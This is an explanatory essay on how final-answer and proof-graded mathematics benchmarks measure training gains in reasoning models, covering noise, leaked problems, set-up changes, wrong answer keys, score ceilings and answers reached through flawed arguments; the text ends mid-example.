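# Final-answer and proof benchmarks for reasoning models: what each can show about training gains

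## The two kinds of test and the claim they are used to support

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length in writing before it answers. This lets it break the problem into smaller steps and try more than one approach, but it uses more computation per question. Reasoning models were still new in January 2025. Developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

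Researchers often use mathematics problems to measure the result of training. Many tests grade only the final answer, which a program can compare with a key almost instantly. Others require a proof, which someone has to read. The two kinds of test can show different gains from the same round of training, and sometimes only one shows any gain.

### Steps that can change a score

In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) took one mid-sized model through four steps, each of which can change its test score, and called the result SU-01.

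Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example solutions. SU-01 learned from about 338,000 examples, all written by a larger model. Some show how to check and repair a solution.

Answer-rewarded training is reinforcement learning that rewards an attempt when its final answer matches the answer key. The model attempts a problem several times, and a checker marks each attempt 1 or 0. Training then makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The working between question and answer has no direct effect on the reward. Researchers call this method RLVR, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expands as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

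Proof-rewarded training uses much the same methods, but the reward is a grader's score for the whole argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to be that grader. It gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Li and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader for SU-01.

Test-time scaling uses more computation on each problem without changing the model. SU-01, for instance, drafts a proof, writes a bug report on it, fixes the errors and repeats this until the proof keeps passing its checks or the budget runs out.

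### What gets checked, and who checks it

Li and colleagues sort their benchmarks into "answer-verifiable" and "non-verifiable" ones. These common terms conflate what is marked (the final answer or the argument) with who or what marks it (a program that applies fixed rules, or a judge, who may be a person or another language model).

| | A program checks it | A person or a model judges it |
|---|---|---|
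| **Final answer** | Contest problems with a number as the answer | Problems whose answer is a formula or a set, which people can write in many ways |
| **Whole argument** | Formal proofs, in a language such as Lean | Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, from school olympiads to research |

Formal proofs show why the two questions should be kept separate. A formal proof is a whole argument, but a program can check every step, so "verifiable" tasks aren't limited to those that ask only for a final answer. "Non-verifiable" means only that no easy mechanical check exists; experts can still judge such work, given time.

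The best-known benchmark that checks final answers is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives them three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong answers (MAA, 2008). Here is Problem 11 from the first paper of 2000, slightly reworded from a Hugging Face dataset. Let *S* be the sum of all fractions *a/b*, where *a* and *b* are positive divisors of 1000 with no common factor greater than 1. What is the greatest integer that does not exceed *S*/10?

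The answer in the key is 248. A careful solver finds that *S* is 2480.437, which gives 248. A solver who forgot the fraction 1/8 would get 2480.312, and one who counted the fraction 8/1 twice would also get a wrong total, but both totals still give 248. The program marks all three solvers correct. AMO-Bench, a harder test, also scores final answers.

Some answers are harder to match than integers. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer key that gives a set as a union of two intervals, while the model writes "all real numbers except -4". They use a language model to check whether the two agree. Their test, IMO-AnswerBench, is still an answer-checked benchmark because the language model grades only the answer, not the working.

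A proof-graded benchmark has people or models grade the whole written argument. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which takes its contestants largely from the top scorers on the AIME, sets six proof questions over two days. An easier example is the first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in 1959, which asks for a proof that the fraction (21*n* + 4)/(14*n* + 3) is in lowest terms for every natural number *n*. An answer key would not help in grading this problem, because the question already states the conclusion. A good solution uses the fact that 3(14*n* + 3) − 2(21*n* + 4) = 1, so any number that divides both the top and the bottom must divide 1. The grader has to recognize that checking the first hundred values of *n* does not prove the general claim. IMO-ProofBench, also by Luong and colleagues, has 60 problems at about olympiad level, each graded from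 0 to 7.

In Lean, the same claim is written `Nat.gcd (21*n + 4) (14*n + 3) = 1`, for every natural number `n`. The model must write a proof in Lean, which the Lean program accepts or rejects. Nobody has to follow the argument, but somebody should check that the formal statement matches the original problem. ArXivLean, a benchmark in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), tests models on writing such proofs for results from recent research papers.

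Research problems with solutions in ordinary prose are among those that take the most work to grade. First Proof, a project by university mathematicians, collected "lemmas", theorems proved on the way to a larger result. The contributors had solved them but not yet published the solutions, so no model could find the solutions online, according to the Harvard Department of Mathematics in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. For the second batch, referees worked blind and rated each solution on a four-step scale from essentially flawless to rejected, according to Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch* (2026). Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, said one of the main findings was "how hard it is to check these solutions", Harvard FAS reported.

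A model's working varies from one attempt to the next on any test, so evaluators often let it try each problem several times. Avg@k is the average score over k attempts. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on newly released competitions, uses four attempts per question, and Li and colleagues use four or eight on their answer-checked tests. A model that solves a problem in two of four attempts scores half a point. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so the same four attempts would score a full point.

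### From a higher score to better reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described an experiment that set the pattern for much later work. DeepSeek took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with rewards for correct final answers and for keeping to a required format. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning had improved the model's reasoning.

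Companies now routinely argue this way in their announcements. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that developers present progress in reasoning as accuracy on final answers, even on benchmarks described as testing "reasoning". DeepSeek's claim was about reasoning in a broad sense. A stricter version matters to anyone who wants to rely on a model's working as well as its answer: the score rose after training, so the model reasons more rigorously. Here, "more rigorously" means that more of the model's attempts contain a valid argument, one whose working is correct and complete enough to establish its conclusion. Inferring this from the score requires four premises.

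1. The rise is not noise, leaked problems or marking error.
2. More right answers mean more valid arguments.
3. Training caused the change, rather than extra computation or a change in how the model writes up its solutions.
4. The gain carries over to other kinds of problem.

Developers need to know which of these are true so they can choose the training steps worth paying for, and outside evaluators need to know before they report what a model can do.

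Noise, leaked problems and marking errors can all affect an AIME score. A year's two AIME papers contain only 30 problems. In Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a small OpenAI model scored 77% with a standard error of about 8 points, so two models ten points apart on a single run each may be equally good. Noise of that size cannot explain DeepSeek's 62-point gain. Leaks are harder to rule out, because the gain was measured on the 2024 AIME, and Balunovic and colleagues later found strong signs that most leading models had already seen that material. The base model's 15.6% suggests that exposure alone had not helped it much. Training could still have made it better at recalling what it had seen, and the score cannot show whether it did. Marking errors can raise or lower a score, and on a test this small a few of them make a visible difference to the total.

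**Answers and arguments.** Ten months after the DeepSeek-R1 paper, researchers at the same company stated the objection themselves. Shao and colleagues wrote that a model can reach the correct answer through flawed logic or fortunate errors, and that models trained on answer rewards still often produce invalid proofs. Luong and colleagues add that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. Balunovic and colleagues worry about brute-force enumeration as well, which seems to me a different complaint

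: a complete list of cases, however ugly, is a valid argument.

DeepSeek's run shows how hard it is to separate the effects of training, computation and presentation. Late in training, the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (word fragments), and it attributes a jump in both score and attempt length at that point to the change. Taking a vote among repeated attempts then raised the finished model's score from 77.9% to 86.7% without further training. Test-time scaling similarly raised SU-01's score on IMO-ProofBench, a proof benchmark, from 57.6% to 70.2%.

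McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with inference budgets far above the usual ones. Scores on several of the benchmarks, including the mathematics test FrontierMath, kept rising well past the point where published evaluations normally stop. They recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets, over a wide range. The same advice applies to comparing a model before and after training, but if training teaches the model to work for longer, a matched budget will hide some of a real gain.

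Presentation affects scores mostly on proof-graded tests. The human judges in *Beyond Benchmarks* found that one open model's solutions were often too short and left out important details. Training such a model to write more fully could raise its grade without helping it solve any new problems. Whether that counts as better reasoning depends on what was missing, since a proof with a real gap does not establish its conclusion.

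Li and colleagues used only mathematics and physics in the reinforcement-learning stages for SU-01, then tested it on olympiad questions from other sciences. It scored 69.4% in chemistry, against 57.5% for the starting model, and 25.0% in biology, against 27.5%, a difference too small to mean much. They interpret the chemistry result as transfer to subjects outside the training. That is plausible, but the example solutions in the earlier fine-tuning stage included general scientific reasoning, so chemistry may not have been entirely new to the model. These questions are also graded by their answers, and a gain that transfers from physics to chemistry on such questions may still not extend to proofs.

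## What a rise in an answer-checked score can consist of

DeepSeek's 62-point gain on the AIME was far too large to be noise. Developers now often report gains of a few points, partly because their models start from much higher scores, and such small gains need closer inspection. Luck, leaked problems, a change in the test set-up and faulty marking can each raise a score without the model getting better at mathematics. Some of these, and a test that has become too easy, can also hide a real improvement.

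A wrong answer key marks correct answers wrong both before and after training, so it usually makes a real gain look smaller. A fault whose effect changes during training is more serious, because it can raise the score without any real gain.

### Two harder tests

AMO-Bench and IMO-AnswerBench are as easy to mark as the AIME but use harder problems. *AMO-Bench* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 new problems written by people with experience of olympiad mathematics. At least three experts reviewed each problem blind, checking that the statement was clear, the solution was correct, and the mathematics stayed within the usual olympiad syllabus. To catch recycled problems, the team searched existing datasets for matching ten-word sequences, searched the web, and asked the reviewers whether they had seen anything similar.

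Last, the team filtered for difficulty. An expert had to judge each problem at least as hard as an IMO problem, and several strong models each attempted it three times. The team kept the problem only if at least two of those models failed at least once. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 49% chance of failing at least once in three attempts, so some problems probably passed because the models were unlucky. Low scores also partly reflect how the team chose the problems. This matters little when comparing one model before and after training, but it makes the test a poor guide to how well models do at olympiad mathematics in general.

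A program marks the 39 of the 50 problems whose answers are numbers, sets or formulas. For a formula, it substitutes several sets of values for the variables and checks that the model's expression and the key give the same results. The other 11 answers need some description, so a small OpenAI model judges each response five times and the majority decides. One of these problems asks for the minimum of a sum of squares of *n* numbers, and the key gives 12 when *n* = 3 and 6*n*²/5 when *n* is 4 or more. The marker has to notice that a response giving 6*n*²/5 for every *n* has missed the exception. Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 marked responses by hand and found that 99.2% of the marks were right.

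The later version of *AMO-Bench* tested 36 models, with 32 attempts at every problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 63.1%, and most of the others scored below 50%. The first version (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models and had a best score of 52.4%, so newer models raised the record by almost 11 points. The newest models in the later version date from December 2025. Wizwand's *Mathematical Reasoning on AMO-Bench (accuracy)*, a web page that collects results, lists a few more from May 2026, led by SU-01 with 59.8% and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 58.8%. These mid-sized models come close to the best score from the previous December, so 63.1% is out of date as a measure of what the strongest models can do.

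IMO-AnswerBench is eight times as large. Luong and colleagues picked 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. To make remembered solutions to these public problems less useful, they renamed points, changed numbers, added irrelevant details, or restated the whole problem in other terms.

One example comes from the 2017 Austrian olympiad. The original problem asks for the maximum of *x* + *y* + *z* for positive numbers satisfying 16*xyz* = (*x* + *y*)²(*x* + *z*)². The altered version asks for the maximum of *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle and *a*²*b*² = 2(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*c* + *a* − *b*). Substituting *x* = *a* + *b* − *c*, *y* = *b* + *c* − *a* and *z* = *c* + *a* − *b* turns the first equation into the second, except for the factor of 2, which changes the answer from 4 to 8. A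 model that had memorized "4" would get the new problem wrong, but one that understood the original method could use it again.

AnswerAutoGrader, the language model that marks the answers, agreed with human graders on 791 of 800 solutions. Eight of its nine errors were correct answers that it rejected, so it lowers scores slightly. The solutions came from only two models, and the error rate could differ for a model that writes its answers in an unusual way.

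### Problems that do not fit the format

Many olympiad problems, such as proofs, cannot be tested with a short answer. Yes-or-no questions are also a poor fit because a guess is right half the time. Luong and colleagues avoided such problems and reworded others so that their answers are hard to guess.

One of the original problems asks for all integers *m* ≥ 2 with a certain property. The answer, every odd number and every power of 2, can be phrased in many ways. The altered version asks how many such integers there are up to 2000, which is 1009. Another original problem asks whether an equation has infinitely many solutions for some integer *n*. The altered version changes the equation slightly and asks for the smallest such *n*, which is 3.

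Some proof problems can be reworded to have a checkable answer, but this changes what they test. A geometry problem from the 2024 selection test for the US team asks for a proof that an angle is 45°. The altered version asks for the angle divided by three. A solver could get 15 by measuring an accurate drawing or calculating with coordinates, without finding out why the angle is always 45°. The problem about *m* has a similar weakness, because someone who notices the pattern in small cases can count to 1009 without proving anything.

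Requiring a short final answer affects geometry the most. Luong and colleagues note that most olympiad geometry asks for proofs, and their own geometry questions tend to ask for angles and lengths. Only five of AMO-Bench's 50 problems are geometry. Inequality proofs, impossibility proofs and most existence questions are also hard to include without turning them into different problems. Even a perfectly measured rise on these tests therefore shows progress on a selected part of mathematics, where every problem has an answer short enough to mark.

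### Noise

A score on 30 or 50 problems depends on which problems happen to be in the test. The standard error measures how far such a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems. If a model scores *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is at most

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This is an upper bound because, for a given average, marks are most spread out when each is either 0 or 1. When each question's mark is an average over several attempts, many marks fall between 0 and 1, so the true error is smaller.

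| Test | Questions | Example score | Standard error, at most | 95% range, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's AIME | 30 | 90% | 5.5 points | ±10.7 |
| AMO-Bench | 50 | 60% | 6.9 points | ±13.6 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 77% | 2.1 points | ±4.1 |

Related questions carry less information than independent ones, so a test with several variants of the same problem would do worse than the formula suggests.

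More attempts at each question help, but only with part of the error. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's chance of solving question *i*, and *k* the number of attempts at each question. The variance of the average score, which is the square of the standard error, has two parts:

(variance of *p*ᵢ between questions)/*n* + (average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ))/(*nk*).

The first part comes from the choice of problems and does not depend on *k*. The second comes from variation between the model's attempts at the same problem, and it shrinks as *k* grows. A thousand attempts at each of 50 problems would therefore measure the model's performance on those 50 very precisely, but would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

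Liu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's score on AMO-Bench as 63.1%, plus or minus 1.4 points. They got that range by simulating repeated attempts at the same problems, so it covers only the variation between attempts. Calculating from their figures gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for the choice of problems, or a range of roughly ±11 points. The wider range is needed to judge how well the model would do on new problems of this kind, while the narrower one applies only to rerunning it on the same problems.

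Even when two runs get the same score, a good deal of it can be due to luck. For *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the research group Epoch AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 research-level problems, once in the web app and once through Epoch's own software. Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same, so together they solved eight.

Comparing two models, or one model before and after training, is easier than measuring either one alone, because both face the same questions. Some problems are hard for everyone, and that difficulty cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other question by question. Write *d*ᵢ for the difference on question *i* and *d̄* for the average difference. The standard error of the gain is then

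√( Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

Liu and colleagues call a difference significant if *d̄* is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Suppose a model gets 25 of 50 problems right before training and 30 after, a gain of 10 points. It has gained eight problems it used to get wrong and lost three it used to get right. The paired formula gives a standard error of 6.5 points, much smaller than the 9.9 points from treating the two scores as unrelated. The 95% range still runs from about −3 to +23 points, so the result is compatible with no gain. If the same pattern appeared on 400 problems, with 64 gained and 24 lost, the standard error would fall to 2.3 points and the gain would be clear.

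The same calculation shows that the AMO-Bench ranking is much less certain than the list of scores suggests. Gemini 3 Pro could rank anywhere from first to fourth. GPT-5.1 scored 6.7 points less, but no model beats it significantly, so it could rank anywhere from first to 13th. Kimi K2 Thinking scored only 0.4 points less than GPT-5.1, but one model does beat it significantly. This can happen because the paired test depends on which problems each model solved as well as on how many. Liu and colleagues describe the first three models as a "clear top tier", which is hard to reconcile with those ranges. Comparing every model with every other also means making hundreds of comparisons at the 95% level, so some differences will look significant by chance.

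The paired formula requires the result for each question, but many announcements give only the total. Balunovic and colleagues have released the responses to each MathArena question, so outsiders can do the calculation.

### Leaked problems

If a model had memorized a leaked answer perfectly, its score would be too high both before and after training, and the gain would look too small. A false gain occurs when the model has only partly memorized the answer and training improves its recall, as may have happened with DeepSeek's model.

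Two papers from 2025 showed how misleading a rise in an answer-checked score can be. Both used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model that many research groups had used to study answer-rewarded training. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from a dataset that had been public for years.

Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model with rewards that carried no useful information. Rewarding only wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score by about 24 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on rewards that identified the right answers. The uninformative rewards produced little or no gain in most Llama and OLMo models.

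"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" argues that training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores by strengthening something the model could already do. The model often writes Python code as part of its working, although it cannot run the code, and its solutions with code tend to be more accurate. During this training, the share of solutions containing code rose from about 65% to more than 90%. The paper attributes this increase to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, which in practice favors whatever the model already does most often.

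Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that a Qwen2.5 model had seen MATH-500 problems in training. They gave it the first 60% of the text of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the remaining 40% word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct final answer for 53.6%. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems that appeared after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's rate of word-for-word completion fell to zero.

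On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random and inverted rewards did not.

The completion test is strong evidence of a leak, because a model is very unlikely to complete half of a set of unfamiliar questions word for word. But the leak may not account for the whole 21-point gain, since the model could have memorized the problems and also benefited from writing more code. The arithmetic experiment supports the leak explanation, but long calculations are a much narrower task than competition mathematics. The two explanations also have different consequences for the first premise. The rise in right answers was false if the model was recalling them, but real if it had learned to use its better method more often. In the second case, the mistake would be to credit the rewards with teaching it the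 mathematics.

The completion test is easy for anyone who can run the model, and so is a control run with random rewards. A second defense is to alter the problems. Luong and colleagues ran five models on the original and altered versions of IMO-AnswerBench, and every model scored between 1.8 and 3.5 points lower on the altered one. (Their text mentions a gap of 11.2 points for one model, but their results table shows 3.5 for it.) Memory of the originals could explain the drop, but so could added difficulty, since irrelevant details and extra steps are bound to make some problems harder. Scores also did not fall in every subject, as Grok 4 did 2.6 points better on the altered number theory problems. If the alterations removed most of the benefit of memory, a few points is a rough upper estimate of how much these models gained from having seen the originals.

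New problems are the most direct defense, but only until models can train on them. AMO-Bench has been public since October 2025, so its originality checks protect only the results of models whose training data ends before then. The same limitation applies to the AIME 2026 from the day people began posting solutions. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems in its FrontierMath test private, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for part of it. Of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the GPT-5 Pro test, OpenAI had access to 28, and Epoch AI held back the other 20 so that it could compare results on the two groups.

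### Changes in the set-up

Running a benchmark involves many choices that the score doesn't show, such as how to phrase the prompt, how long the model may work, how much randomness to allow in its output, and whether it may run code.

A model's score can depend heavily on how much working it does before it answers. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on AMO-Bench at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and it scored 25.9%, 47.3% and 52.4%. The score doubled from low to high with no change in training. For their main results, they gave every model the longest output it allowed, which at least avoids marking a model wrong because it ran out of space. A tighter limit can produce a false rise in a before-and-after comparison. If training teaches a model to finish sooner, fewer of its attempts get cut off, and its score goes up even if it could already have solved the same problems with more space.

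Two careful organizations can also get very different scores for the same model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI reported 11%, a gap that a commenter on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained about. A developer who used one figure as the "before" score and the other as the "after" score would see a 21-percentage-point gain or loss in an unchanged model.

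In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) took small reasoning models for which other groups had reported improvements and retested them under one standard set-up. Scores varied with the random seed, sampling settings, prompt format, and even the hardware and software used to run the model. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 points, so a change in just a few answers can look like progress. Many of the gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than originally reported, especially on the 2024 AIME. Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up better, including on newer problems.

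Their result means that a published baseline from another group is a poor "before" score. The developer should rerun both versions of the model on the same machines with the same settings, enough times to see how much the score varies between identical runs. The result does not mean that reinforcement learning fails to raise scores. They looked mostly at small models that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, where less improvement may have been left to find.

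The required answer format is also part of the set-up. Liu and colleagues sorted 69 failed attempts at AMO-Bench problems by cause. Ten failed because of the output format and another four because the model had not followed instructions, which together make up a fifth of the sample. Only four were calculation errors. The sample is too small, and the choice of cases too unclear, to apply these fractions to the whole benchmark. Still, a model that learns during training to put its answer in the required box will score higher without getting better at mathematics. Answer-rewarded training teaches this because an answer that the program cannot read earns no reward.

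To check whether a gain comes from better answer formatting, an evaluator can have a person or a language model re-mark the attempts the model made before the training and accept the right answer in any form. If most of the gain disappears, the model mainly learned how to present its answers.

### Wrong answer keys

Harder problems are harder to write correctly, and FrontierMath has some of the hardest of any answer-checked benchmark. Expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed them, and a typical one would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. The model may run code while it works, then submits its answer as a short Python function whose output a program compares with the answer key.

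In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people checked the flags, the final figure rose to 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The errors were spread fairly evenly, affecting 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, the hardest.

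Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on the lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4. So the errors had lowered the scores much more than they had changed the ranking, as one would expect from a fault that affects every model about equally.

Wrong answer keys mainly make a score understate a training gain. If 42% of the keys are wrong and a model's answer never matches a wrong key, training that raises the share of problems it solves by 10 points will raise its score by only 5.8 points. This is close to a worst case, since some of FrontierMath's errors may have left the answer usable, and a model can make the same mistake as the person who wrote the problem.

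Errors in a benchmark can also be mistaken for a limit on what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that in October 2025, before the audit, Epoch AI estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, and counted 57% of the problems as solved at least once. Some of the unsolved problems presumably had errors that kept a correct answer from being marked correct. Models improved a great deal between October and June, so the later scores cannot show how many of the unsolved problems had such errors.

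Errors in an answer key can help detect contamination. If a model keeps giving the key's wrong answer when other strong models agree on a different one, it may have been exposed to the key. Evaluators who find such errors should check which models matched the key on those questions before deleting them.

The AIME is much safer from errors in its official answers, because thousands of students take it and a mistake would come to light quickly. FrontierMath's problems were private, which protected them from leaks but also kept away most of the people who might have noticed the mistakes.

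### Ceilings

The best models now get nearly every AIME question right, which limits its use as a benchmark. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran each model eight times on the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025. By April 2026, its *AIME* page listed a best score of 98.13% and twelve models above 95%, and the company has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. The median human contestant has usually solved four to six of the 15 questions, and contestants must first qualify through another contest.

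Scores are also close to the maximum on new questions. A table on the website AlphaNeural lists AIME 2026 scores for seven models, ranging from 94.6% to 99.2%, a difference of less than one and a half questions.

On a 30-question test run once before training and once after, a model that starts above 80% cannot show a statistically significant gain, even if it then scores 100%. If training made no difference, each question whose result changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction. Five changes in the same direction would then happen by chance about 6% of the time, counting both directions, and six about 3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the evaluator therefore needs at least six questions to change from wrong to right, even if none change back. Six questions are 20 points on this test, and a model that starts above 80% got at most five wrong.

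Repeated attempts make the measurement finer, because they can show that a model now solves a question nine times in ten instead of half the time. They don't add questions on which the model can improve. A model that reliably solves 28 of the 30 questions has only two left, and whether it improves on those two gives very little evidence about its progress in mathematics generally.

Harder tests separate the same models much better. Liu and colleagues report scores for six models on several benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5.4 points behind GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 (89.2% against 94.6%) and 13.7 points behind on AMO-Bench. The AIME compressed the difference between the models and would also compress a training gain of the same size, so a developer who looked only at the AIME might drop a training method that worked.

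Scores on the harder tests are also approaching the maximum. The best score on IMO-AnswerBench was 80.0% when Luong and colleagues published it in 2025, and the AlphaNeural table lists six models between 81% and 91%. A model at 91% still has about 36 of the 400 questions left to gain, more than a whole AIME contains. But as scores get close to 100%, marking errors become a large part of the remaining gap. If the marker rejects 1.5% of right answers, as AnswerAutoGrader did in its trial, a perfect model would score 98.5%.

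Greg Burnham argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the usual recipe for reasoning benchmarks is obsolete. That recipe is a plain-text task that a human expert could do in several hours and whose output is easy to grade. He suggests dropping at least one of these conditions. For mathematics, the obvious one to drop is easy grading, although for some purposes it is the one most worth keeping.

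### Measuring many versions of a model

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and wants to know whether each is better than the last. A single run may produce dozens of checkpoints, and there may be several runs with different settings, so experts can't read proofs from all of them.

Liu and colleagues tested 36 models on 50 problems, with 32 attempts per model at each problem, for a total of 57,600 attempts. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 9,600 hours. A program marked most of them, and a small language model marked the rest. Luong and colleagues had people grade written proofs from 14 public models, and collected 840 solutions, one per model for each problem.

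Because marking takes little effort, the test is also easy to repeat. The marking standard stays the same from the first checkpoint to the fiftieth, and another laboratory can apply the same rules. Most of the faults above also matter less when comparing checkpoints. If every checkpoint answers the same questions under the same settings, the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out, and errors in the key affect all checkpoints alike. Leaks and learned formatting cancel out less completely, because training can change how much they help.

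Measuring many checkpoints makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and luck gives each score a standard error of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will, on average, be more than 5 points above the checkpoints' true level, and a developer who reports that score will be including those points of luck. The developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and measuring it again on another, which takes little work when a program does the marking.

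For this job, a few hundred questions of mixed difficulty are more useful than 30 famous ones. The developer can run them overnight, see which training settings increase the number of right answers, and reserve the expensive graders for the few checkpoints that look promising.

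## What a right answer says about the argument behind it

Even if a developer has ruled out the faults that can falsely raise a score, a trained model that gets more answers right may not produce more valid arguments. That depends on how often its flawed attempts end in the right answer, which a test that checks only final answers does not measure.

### Two ways to gain 15 points

Let *p* be the valid share, the fraction of a model's attempts that contain a valid argument. Let α be the chance that a valid argument ends in the answer on the key, and let β be the lucky-answer rate, the chance that a flawed attempt ends in that answer anyway. Each attempt is either valid or flawed, so the model's score is

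*A* = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β.

On a well-made test, α is close to 1, because a valid argument leads to the right answer and can be marked wrong only if the key is wrong or the grading program misreads the answer. On the original FrontierMath, which had many faulty problems, α was probably well below 1. A "lucky" answer is any right answer without a valid argument behind it, including good guesses, remembered answers and mistakes that cancel out.

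Suppose α = 1, so every valid argument leads to the right answer. A model that writes a valid argument in 40% of its attempts and gets the right answer in 25% of the others scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55, or 55%. If it scores 70% after training, it could be writing valid arguments more often, or getting the right answer more often without one.

| | Valid share *p* | Lucky-answer rate β | Score *A* | Right answers with a valid argument (*p*/*A*) |
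|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 25% | 55% | 73% |
| After, if *p* rose | 60% | 25% | 70% | 86% |
| After, if β rose | 40% | 50% | 70% | 57% |

If *p* rose, the model now writes valid arguments for more problems than before. If only β rose, it writes no more valid arguments than before, and a right answer is now weaker evidence that the working is sound, which leaves anyone who relies on that working worse off. The share of valid arguments could even have fallen, since a model with *p* = 0.30 and β = 0.57 also scores 70%.

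A higher score means more valid arguments as long as β stays the same, even if β is large. The score then rises by (1 − β) times the gain in *p*, so it understates the improvement. With β at 25%, 20 more valid arguments in every hundred attempts add only 15 points. If β changes, a higher score may not mean more valid arguments. There is some reason to suspect that answer-rewarded training changes β, because it gives a right answer the same reward whether or not the argument behind it is valid.

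### How flawed work earns the mark

Flawed attempts at an AIME problem are rarely random guesses, which would be right one time in a thousand. Many use a method that happens to give the right answer to that problem.

A solver can reach a right answer by extending a pattern from the first few cases without asking why it holds. Asked for the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, such a solver finds that the first few sums are 1, 4, 9 and 16, guesses *n*², and correctly answers 10,000. The same method fails when the solver is asked how many regions a circle is divided into if straight lines join every pair of six points on it and no three lines cross at the same point inside. One, two, three, four and five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, so the solver answers 32. The correct number is 31, because the circle starts as one region and each of the 15 lines and 15 crossings adds one more.

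The solver made the same mistake both times. For the odd numbers, one more line would have fixed it, since (*n* + 1)² − *n*² = 2*n* + 1, the next odd number, so the pattern always holds. This method would get full marks on a test of problems like the first and no marks on a test of problems like the second. β therefore depends on the problems as much as on the model, and a value measured on one benchmark may be badly wrong for another.

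One error in models' proofs is to draw a general conclusion from a few specific cases. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "over generalization", and *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) calls it "proof by example". *Brains vs. Bytes* also illustrates a closely related error with a problem that asks for all functions *f* on the real numbers with *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x f*(*x*) − *y f*(*y*). The model tests some simple forms, finds that *f*(*x*) = *kx* works, and gives that as the solution. This is the complete answer, but the model does not explain why no other functions work.

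Olympiad problems that ask for a best possible value are especially easy to answer this way. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, give an example that asks for the largest constant *C* such that, for all real *a*, *b* and *c*,

√(*a*² + (1 − *b*)²) + √(*b*² + (1 − *c*)²) + √(*c*² + (1 − *a*)²) ≥ *C*.

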